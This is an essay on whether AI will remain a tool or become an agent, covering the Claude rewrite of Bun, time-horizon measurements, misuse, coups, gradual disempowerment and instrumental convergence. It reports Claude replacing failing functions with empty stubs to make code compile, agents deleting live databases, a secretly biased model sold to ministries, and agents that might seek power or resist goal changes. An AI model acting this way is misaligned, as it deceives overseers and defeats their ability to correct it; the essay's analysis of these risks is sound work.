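The pressure to build agents is easiest to see in software. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and until this year it consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to translate it into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. Up to 64 copies worked at once and wrote as many as 1,300 lines a minute. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew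 the code well would have needed a year.

Sumner didn't approve each step. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then one copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions rather than the code. For instance, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewing copies to reject suspicious workarounds. Once every test passed, he checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code himself.

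The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer would have needed about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to check them all, which would have erased most of the advantage. Sumner compared many passages with the original, but he mainly checked the process that produced the new code.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the story, and the estimate of three engineers is his own. But Anthropic's coding agent has run on the new version since June. The conditions were also unusually good, because Claude had a working program to copy and Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks that work in any programming language. Even so, 19 known faults got through, mostly where code that looks the same in both languages behaves differently. All have since been fixed. The case supports the economic claim for work that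 a machine can check, but not for work such as choosing a hospital's suppliers, where no test suite can show whether a new supplier will deliver in a flood.

### Does acting make a system smarter?

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know, to the nearest hour, how long a vaccine lasts outside the fridge, and knows only that the answer lies between 0 and 1,024 hours. If it tests vials after random lengths of time, it will need roughly a thousand tests. If it always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, it will need ten, because 2^10 = 1,024. In simple problems like this one, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random tests but only about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

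Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, because this let it explore positions that had never come up in those games. Programs trained only on human games can also fail badly against a strategy so poor that none of the players tried it.

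Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, and then it does exactly what a tool would do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out the resources needed to build and train the agent. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take far more computation to train.

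A larger difficulty is that the essay counts a wide range of things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of a picture to concentrate on and a training program's choice of which example to use next. These choices improve systems, but none requires power over the world outside the computer. In the vaccine example, a program could name the next test and a technician could run it, which is how Bengio's Scientist AI would do research. Even AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board. So the evidence shows that a system learns more when it can choose what to look at. It gives less reason to think the system must also be free to spend money or send messages, except for skills such as negotiation, which people can learn only by practising in the real world.

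Later evidence about research is mixed. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models were weak at deciding what is worth finding out, which is the skill a self-directed learner needs most.

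AI already seems to speed up the development of AI. METR estimated that scores on a benchmark used by Anthropic had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI probably accounted for much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this conclusion.

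### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak answered Gwern when GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was still current. He agreed that agents were useful and that people would build them, and he didn't insist on keeping a person in every decision. But he disagreed about where intelligence comes from. He argued that training a model to predict a fixed collection of data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He called the resulting predictor an "intelligence forklift" and put its share of GPT-3.5's training computation at 99.9%, with the rest going into a light adapter that turned the predictor into a chatbot. On this view tools and agents don't compete, because an agent is a specialised layer on top of a very large predictor that supplies most of the intelligence.

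This described the models of the time well. They had learned chemistry, law and several languages from text they couldn't influence, without choosing any experiments. But developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

By Barak's own figure, developers used one unit of computation on the adapter for every 999 on prediction, so they had room to train the adapter much more. A hundredfold increase in the adapter's computation would raise the total by only about 10% and bring the adapter's share to 9%. A thousandfold increase would nearly double the total and bring the adapter's share to half. Developers don't generally publish how they divide their computation, so the present split is uncertain, but Barak's 99.9% for prediction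 is a poor guide to models trained for long periods on coding tasks.

The two positions have moved closer together. AlphaGo learned first from prediction and then from practice, and language models have followed the same path. Prediction gives a model broad knowledge, as Barak argued, and practice then takes it further wherever something can score its attempts, as Gwern argued.

Even if Barak's picture were still accurate, it would give little reason to hope that AI will remain a tool. If nearly all the computation goes into the predictor, anyone who has a predictor can turn it into an agent with little extra computation. A layer that uses a small share of the computation can also greatly change what the system does.

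### Carlsmith's three reasons

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks more narrowly whether people will have reason to build systems that plan. He means systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand the world well enough to predict how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. A program that only writes a business plan on request doesn't meet this definition.

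Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all require someone to choose actions for their likely results, often in new situations that allow little trial and error. Dividing the work among separate programs doesn't remove this requirement, because the programs together can still form an agent. Carlsmith's example is an automated chief executive. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. A person could do the judging instead, as a check, but Carlsmith thinks this could become harder as the other programs get faster.

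Companies may also build agents because of the training techniques available. Few useful tasks come with many training examples, so the cheapest method may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each task, even when the task needs no planning. Carlsmith compares this to customers who only want tables but end up with flammable ones because flammable wood is the cheapest material.

Planning could also arise unintentionally, as a *by-product of sophistication*. In that case the AI becomes an agent by accident, which is the same worry Hubinger and colleagues had about planners inside a network. The case of available techniques falls between accident and intent, because the developer knows that the system plans but wanted the system for something else.

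Carlsmith points out that the more planning helps with a task, the more likely it is that training hard on the task will produce planning even if no one intended it. Evidence that agents are commercially valuable should therefore make it seem more likely both that companies will build agents on purpose and that agents will arise by accident.

He is cautious in his claims, partly because he thinks people have a poor record of predicting that machines will need the abilities humans use for a task. For example, they might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars had little. Specialised systems may also be cheaper, and people may avoid building systems that plan because they are dangerous or might deserve moral concern. He writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that systems without planning could do the same work.

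### How far companies have gone

An agent needs functions it can call, such as one that sends an email or reads a database. Developers often publish these functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. *How are AI agents used?* (Merlin Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 of them, created between November 2024 and February 2026 and collected from 19,388 public sources. A language model sorted the functions by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 examples and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

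Functions that act made up 36% of those published, but people downloaded them more often than the rest. Their share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the increase came from general-purpose functions, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a computer.

The download figures cover about a fifth of the sources, and they count installations, not how often agents use the functions. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect developers trying things out, and software work accounts for 90% of downloads. File edits and bank transfers both count as actions, and most actions support work of medium importance. The figures also leave out AI systems that call no functions. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, function calling accounted for only about 15% of the text processed in late 2025, according to another study that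 Stein cites.

Developers outside the large companies also turn models into agents. One published a function for using Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. AI systems increasingly help write these functions. The share of new sources with visible signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

METR measures AI systems' ability by their *50% time horizon*. Fithian (2026) defines this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* as how long people take to complete software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about four minutes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models reached about a working week in November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

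That is a tenfold increase every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier blog post that found the same pace, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computation and they could no longer scale it up as cheaply. The November figure does not yet show this slowdown.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian found that tasks hardly become harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

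Success half the time is also a low standard for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in February 2026, at 14.5 hours with 50% reliability but only about an hour with 80%. In ordinary work, the horizon may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmarks implied a horizon of about 27 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

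Naam's comparison depends on converting scores from one benchmark to another, and some requests from staff may be too vague for anyone to carry out. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Much office work lacks the clear instructions and definite test of success that benchmark tasks and the translation of Bun had.

### Where people still approve each step

Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it succeeds at a ten-step task in 90% of attempts and a hundred-step task in 37%. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of respondents who had deployed agents limited them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, so the limits may have loosened since.

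Whether approval is worthwhile also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a hospital's agent gets one order in 200 wrong, and a pharmacist can catch any mistake with a check that costs £3. If a wrong insulin order costs £2,000 on average, each check saves an average of £10, more than it costs. If a wrong order of paper towels costs £20, a check saves only 10p, and the hospital should let the agent buy them without approval. If the agent improves to one mistake in 2,000 orders, even the insulin check saves only £1. The hospital would then have reason to keep the check only if it counted something the £2,000 leaves out, such as the harm to a patient who goes without insulin.

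People tend to require human approval before an agent takes an action that can't be undone. Stein describes agents that deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and criminals who tricked agents into handing over cryptocurrency. In each case, the agent needed a function that could do the damage. Whether an agent needs approval is usually a choice, too. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but it also has a mode that skips these requests.

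Companies can also move human approval to a later point instead of removing it. Sumner let Claude write a million lines of code without asking for his approval, but he decided when to merge them, and he delayed the official release further because he wasn't yet confident enough. Bun's automated search for bugs now sends what it finds to Claude, which writes fixes, and people review each one. A person who approves only finished work has less control over how an agent does it, but can still reject it before it affects anyone else.

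### How the 2012 forecast fared

Karnofsky had expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. He had given up that forecast by 2016, but for a while after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it seemed to have been right. The most capable AI system in wide use answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. In 2023, commentators looking back at the old debate were divided. Some were surprised that models with so much knowledge did so little on their own. One who still expected agents promised to admit a serious mistake if, after five years, the best systems still couldn't carry out long series of actions without people, but systems that could do so arrived after three years.

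Limits on what models could do explain the chatbot years better than what companies wanted. An agent that fails half of all four-minute tasks saves nobody much time, so there was little reason to let it act alone. As models became able to complete longer tasks, functions that take actions came to account for most of the downloads. Gwern's economic claim predicts this order of events, though two trends rising together doesn't prove that one caused the other.

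Karnofsky was right that the same system can usually run as a tool or as an agent. The Claude that translated Bun could instead have explained the old code to an engineer and left the rest to them. Tools also remain common, and in late 2025 they may still have handled most of the text that people gave to AI systems. But Karnofsky wrongly inferred that running AI as a tool would become normal because it was possible. Once their most capable models could finish a day's work, companies chose to sell them as agents, although they could have kept them as tools.

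## What could go wrong if AI stays a tool?

If companies had kept their most capable models as tools, nobody would have to worry about an AI system pursuing its own goals. But some people would still use an honest, obedient tool to attack others or to rule them without their consent. People with no bad intentions could also come to rely on these tools so heavily that they couldn't do without them or recognize their mistakes.

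### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

A catastrophe is *existential* if it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause one. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system that nobody can control. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the economy, government and public trust, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up.

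A tool that works perfectly can still weaken the system that relies on it. Suppose a region's hospitals keep a 30-day reserve of insulin. An excellent forecasting tool makes most of that stock look wasteful, so over ten years the managers cut it to three days. The forecasts stay accurate, patients get their insulin and the hospitals save money. Then a storm closes the port for a week. The old reserve would have covered the gap, but now the insulin runs out on the fourth day.

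Kasirzadeh's own thought experiment is set in 2040 and combines many more disruptions, including convincing fake news, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. It describes how a collapse could happen but gives little idea of how likely one is.

Deliberate attacks and seizures of power would mostly be sudden, while a loss of human influence would build up over years. A mistake that many people share could cause harm suddenly or gradually. The slow changes also make the sudden ones worse. For example, an attack on the port would do far more harm if hospitals had a three-day supply of insulin instead of a thirty-day supply.

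Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates catastrophes that would result from human decisions about AI rather than from AI systems defying their operators.

| Kind of catastrophe | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War that AI provokes or makes worse | Moderate | High |
| Totalitarian rule that spreads and cannot be overthrown | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay, in which society becomes ever more fragile | High | Moderate to low |

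Martin bases these ratings on intuition and offers them only as a way to set priorities. The researchers who answered the expert survey behind the work also had little confidence in their own estimates, rating it at a median of 2 out of 7.

### People who want to do harm

Few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and few of those know how. Suppose one person in ten million would carry out such an attack if they could, and one in 100,000 has the skill. If the two traits are independent, a world of eight billion people contains 800 who are willing, but the expected number who are also able is 0.008. If an AI tool gives the skill to one person in 100, that number rises to eight without any change in people's intentions.

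An attacker can do this with a tool that has no goal of its own, because the attacker supplies the goal, asks for help with each step and carries the steps out. Martin considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the most worrying cases in the near term. AI can help with the parts of the work that people do on computers, the potential damage is high, and the barriers that keep such weapons from spreading are falling.

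Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that this can be the main defence against misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A criminal who plans to trick a company's employees by email might ask a model to collect public information about them and then write a persuasive message. Marketing departments ask for the same things, and the model has no access to the plan that makes the criminal's requests harmful.

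Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at later points that an attack has to pass through. Mail filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and suppliers of biological materials can screen their customers. In the invented example, if screening stopped 99 of every 100 attackers, the expected number who could succeed would fall from eight to 0.08, which is still ten times the number before the tool existed.

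Defenders can also use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these programs, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In the early years of the internet, though, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence again. They name schools, hospitals and power grids among the targets at real risk.

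Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest for attacks that society can recover from and learn from. After a cyberattack, a company can restore its files and repair the flaw, but nobody can recall a disease once it has spread. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their view, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also requires materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that no text can fully convey, so there are several places to stop it. Whether that is enough depends on how much of that skill an AI tool can teach.

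### Ruling without other people's help

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Anyone who wants to take or keep power by force needs soldiers, clerks and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse.

An obedient AI system reduces the number of people who have a chance to resist an abuse of power. Suppose a security service needs 10,000 staff to read private messages and list the government's opponents. If each has a 1% chance of refusing or warning the public, at least one almost certainly will. If software reads the messages and 50 people do the rest, the chance that none of them refuses or warns the public is 0.99^50, or about 60%. People still make the arrests, and the software is still a tool, since it only does the bounded task of sorting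 text and has no goal of keeping anyone in power.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 work, covers the most abrupt form of this danger, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Such a group might not need to own the system. A developer could secretly train a model to favour one politician and sell it to every ministry. Its advice on appointments or security would then serve that politician while ministers believed it was neutral.

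Martin thinks permanent totalitarian rule is implausible, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. A would-be dictator would also face rivals with nearly equal AI, since, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, the models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. A monopoly on AI would therefore be harder to keep, although such wide access also makes misuse harder to prevent.

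A lead of a few months might still be enough for a coup, which can succeed within days. A president who already commands the police also has advantages that opponents can't get by downloading the same AI. The normal-technology view offers little reassurance here, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and people's ability to refuse orders matters most in armies.

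### Losing influence by degrees

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues called this *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. According to the summary of their argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), employers replace workers with AI, so people lose both their jobs and their part in economic decisions. AI also comes to produce much of the culture that forms people's opinions, and governments rely on it until they run efficiently with little democratic participation. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Nurses can win concessions by striking today because a hospital can't run without them, but a strike would achieve little if AI could do their work.

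Tools can bring this about even if a person signs every decision. In the earlier example, a system narrowed a million plans down to five, so the leader who chose among them made only about 12% of the selection. People can also lose the knowledge needed to reject all five. If 8% of a region's pharmacists leave each year and their replacements learn the job with a forecasting tool, after ten years only 43% of the staff will have ordered drugs without it, and after twenty years only 19%. The hospitals will still have the right to overrule the tool, but most of the people who would know when to do so will have left.

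No single developer could prevent gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as an unintentional process involving many AI systems, and concludes that much of the remedy is managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that this must leave them powerless. It argues that people would still own the companies and machines, so if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn good wages, governments could tax away more than half and give the money to people. People would still choose which films to watch, even if AI made most of them. Political leaders with truthful AI advisers would see their own loss of power coming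 and have strong reason to stop it.

On this view, the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. The reply's guess is that a world where everybody loses power even though developers have solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The reasoning behind this guess is good, but it offers little comfort to most people, who own little and would lose power if it became concentrated.

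Defenders of the original argument answer that owning something is different from controlling it. HM Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King decides neither the rates nor how the government spends the money. The comparison supports their point about ownership, but not the idea that owners lose control without noticing. English kings fought to keep their power, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to settle the matter.

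Jedlička makes the related criticism that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes the decline worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a backlash in many countries severely limited the use of nuclear power. People might turn against AI in the same way. Jedlička doesn't find this wholly reassuring, because the expectation of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

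Gradual change gives people time to respond, but they may become less able to respond as they wait. A strike works only while employers still need the strikers, and a hospital can return to ordering by hand only while some of its staff remember how. So the objection that society can deal with the problem as it appears is strongest in the early years, but the problem is also easiest to ignore then.

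### The same mistake everywhere

Even an honest tool with careful users will sometimes be wrong. Imagine 1,000 hospitals that each decide how much of an antiviral drug to buy before the flu season. Each has a 1% chance of buying far too little, so about ten run short in a typical year and borrow from their neighbours. The region can cover up to 50 such shortages a year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that more than 50 hospitals run short in the same year is less than one in a billion billion.

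Now all 1,000 hospitals adopt the same forecasting tool, which makes this mistake only once in 1,000 years. The average number of hospitals that run short falls from ten a year to one. But when the tool does make the mistake, every hospital runs short at once and none has anything to lend. The chance of a regional disaster has risen from practically zero to one in 1,000 each year, although each hospital cut its own risk of running short by 90% when it switched.

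Mistakes at real hospitals are less independent than this, because staff read the same textbooks and follow the same official guidance, so the tool adds less danger than these figures imply. It still removes much of the remaining variety in mistakes, and a hospital that looks only at its own results has no reason to notice.

A mistake can also grow as it passes from one system to another, which Kasirzadeh calls an error cascade. This can happen even when each system responds reasonably to the information it receives. If a hospital's tool wrongly forecasts 10% more demand, the wholesaler's tool may treat the larger order as the start of a trend and order 20% more, and the manufacturer's tool may respond by raising production by 40%. When the demand fails to appear, the tools may cut orders just as sharply.

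Dividing AI into many bounded services does not remove this problem. In one of Martin's scenarios, an economy has begun to run on Drexler's AI services. Hackers launch a virus against one country's financial system, but it spreads around the world because many of the services share weaknesses. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money. Drexler recommended using many different systems, but services with different names and tasks can still be copies of one underlying model. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about shared weaknesses, and compare the risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

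Advice can even be right for each user but disastrous when all of them follow it. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If a trusted assistant told a million customers on the same morning that their bank had a 5% chance of failing, each would have good reason to move their savings, and together they would bring the bank down. A financial adviser with 200 clients could give the same honest answer without harming the bank.

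Uniformity lets a supplier correct a shared mistake everywhere in an afternoon, while replacing a wrong figure in 1,000 separate handbooks might take years. The main danger is therefore mistakes that cause harm before anyone notices them, such as underestimating how much medicine to store for a once-in-a-generation emergency.

### Can society manage these risks by ordinary means?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can remain a tool. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They think people can govern it with institutions and methods they already know. They still consider it important, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

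Their argument relies partly on the time organisations need to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect on the economy. Meanwhile, careless companies tend to fail. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and dropped out. Where carelessness is profitable because others suffer the harm, governments have often stepped in, as they did with steamboats, mines and meatpacking.

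Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen some existing problems, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. If AI is a normal technology, they consider these problems far more important than a takeover by misaligned AI. They compare their concern to Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, but they doubt that the result would be existential. They also put less weight than she does on attackers and more on people and companies pursuing their ordinary interests.

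Their own counterexample is social media, where competition did not make companies careful and regulators acted slowly. Researchers still dispute which social harms come from recommendation algorithms, whereas a car crash is easy to trace to the car. Ordinary correction depends on failures that are frequent enough to learn from, small enough to survive and easy to trace to a cause. Email fraud and most software attacks meet these conditions. Gradual loss of influence involves no single event to investigate, a successful coup removes the people who would have investigated it, and a shared tool that fails once in 1,000 years has no smaller failures beforehand to learn from.

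The case for ordinary means has narrowed since 2025, partly because Kapoor and Narayanan have clarified it. Thompson had agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. In their reply, they explain that slow adoption is their argument about the labour market. It doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't need any organisation to change its habits. They now rely on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to deal with misuse. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

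In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves in a rapid cycle. He still defended the comparison with earlier technologies that October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

Adoption may also be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed. In 2025 they saw no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks. By early 2026, functions that let AI systems take actions accounted for most downloads, though mainly for software work. *AI is not normal technology* grants that they may be closer to right than wrong about how slowly jobs will change by 2035. But it argues that some of their predictions about AI's ability to forecast and persuade have already failed or soon will. If AI becomes much more persuasive than people, that would matter more for the concentration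 of power than for jobs.

Overall, the argument gives good reason to think that most misuse and most honest errors are manageable if somebody pays for the filters, reserves and backup systems. It gives much less reason to think that a seizure of power is manageable, or that we can manage institutions that change so slowly that nobody can say when they stopped serving people.

### Which dangers remain if AI becomes an agent?

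Most of the risks of tool AI remain when AI becomes an agent, and several get worse. A criminal who once had to carry out each step of an attack can leave the steps to an agent and run many attacks at once. Refusal might work slightly better, because an agent that handles the whole attack can detect how the steps fit together, whereas a tool receives one innocent-looking request at a time. But a careful criminal could hide the plan again by dividing the work among several agents.

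Agents would also make it easier to rule without other people's help. If they took over most of the work of the 50 people left in the security service, so that only five people still had to agree, the chance that nobody refused would rise from 60% to 95%. An agent could refuse an unlawful order, but only if its developers had trained it to and the people who later controlled it had not trained that out. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* notes that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI and would have few people available to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, a danger that a true tool doesn't pose.

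People's gradual loss of influence would probably speed up if AI agents replaced tools. A pharmacist who approves a tool's suggested orders still sees them and may learn something about the hospital's needs. If an agent places the orders, the hospital can stop employing that pharmacist.

The harm from honest mistakes would change the most if AI became an agent instead of staying a tool. An agent that orders too little antiviral medicine may notice the shortage and buy more that night, while a tool that gave the same bad advice wouldn't correct it until somebody asked again. Agents would also remove the harm that comes from people misreading good advice or acting on it too late. But a pharmacist who remembers the last bad winter might ignore a tool's low forecast and order extra. If every hospital in the region uses the same agent, nobody orders extra, and by the time its copies notice the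 shortage, they are all trying to buy from the same wholesaler.

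## How dangerous are agents, and does it matter whether they were planned?

Agents can cause most of the harm that tools can, and they can also work against the people who try to stop it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contrasts agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable agent with the wrong goal might try to keep people from correcting it, and it could adapt when they changed their methods.

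*Power-seeking* means gaining or keeping resources, options or control because they help with other goals. How dangerous agents are depends largely on how many goals would give them a reason to seek power, and how strong that reason would be.

### Why different goals can call for the same means

Suppose a hospital gives its AI purchasing agent the single goal of keeping the shelves full. The agent can't do that if somebody switches it off, so staying on helps. A bigger budget, accounts with more wholesalers, and a way to stop the managers from changing its goal would also help. Most of these things would still be useful if its goal were to cut costs instead.

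Nick Bostrom called this pattern *instrumental convergence*. He listed five means that serve a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate more digits of π could use more computers, and people might get in its way. Since a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, Bostrom tentatively suggested that catastrophe might be the default outcome of building one.

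Simple versions of the behaviour have appeared in experiments. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) describes a study in which OpenAI had two teams of programs play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Nobody told the programs to collect anything, but over many rounds they learned to hoard objects, build shelters and use ramps because doing so helped them win. The experiment shows that training can produce resource-gathering in a game where resources help, but not how many other goals and situations are like that game.

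### Gallow's random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to an agent that had it from the claim that trying to get power would be rational. People often confuse the two, but only the second predicts what an agent will do. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take up most of their time and probably fail.

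It is easy to invent goals that don't call for Bostrom's means. An agent whose only goal is to shut itself down for good has no reason to survive. An agent that has to fetch a quart of milk as fast as possible would only slow itself down by stopping to gather resources.

In one of Gallow's cases, an agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. If the agent protected its goal, it could never press the left button. By letting its goal change, it can press the left button every other time.

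These cases show that some goals don't lead to power-seeking, which is consistent with Bostrom's claim that a wide range of goals do. To test his claim, Gallow imagines drawing a goal at random. Every way the world could turn out gets a number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers all have the same expected value, and each is independent of the others and equally likely to fall above or below that value.

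An agent with such a goal is equally likely to prefer either option in a single choice between two actions, even if one is taking over a power station and the other is gardening. An agent that values calculating π might want more computers, but it might equally dislike interrupting its calculations to get them. When there are more than two options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

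The agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, while another could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. The value of the uncertain action is an average of four unrelated numbers, and such averages vary only half as much as a single number. The certain action is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's example with three actions, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

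It also tends to keep its present goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its goals and later choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new goals that will make it choose A. The possible outcomes are A with the old goals, B with the old goals, and A with the new goals. If each is equally likely to be the one the agent now values most, it will keep its goals two times in three.

Finally, it leans towards actions that allow more choices later. If a game offers five different prizes, one a day, and ends when the agent takes one, there is a one in five chance that the agent values the first prize most, so there is an 80% chance that it will wait on the first day.

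A bias towards options that leave more choices for later can conflict with a drive to survive, even though it can look like one. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can safely end the game or pull the trigger, which kills it one time in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. All else equal, an agent that makes a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to pull the trigger than to stop, because more of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger.

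The biases can also conflict. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow pointed out that actions that open up more choices tend to be less predictable, and admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

Even where the biases agree, they may not make any one action probable. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't choose either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim about catastrophe.

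Keeping one's goals did best in this analysis of the five means on Bostrom's list. But a later paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, disputes even that one, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Goals that resemble ours

Gallow's result depends on drawing goals at random. Gallow agrees that this is the assumption to challenge, but asks critics which other distribution of goals they would use.

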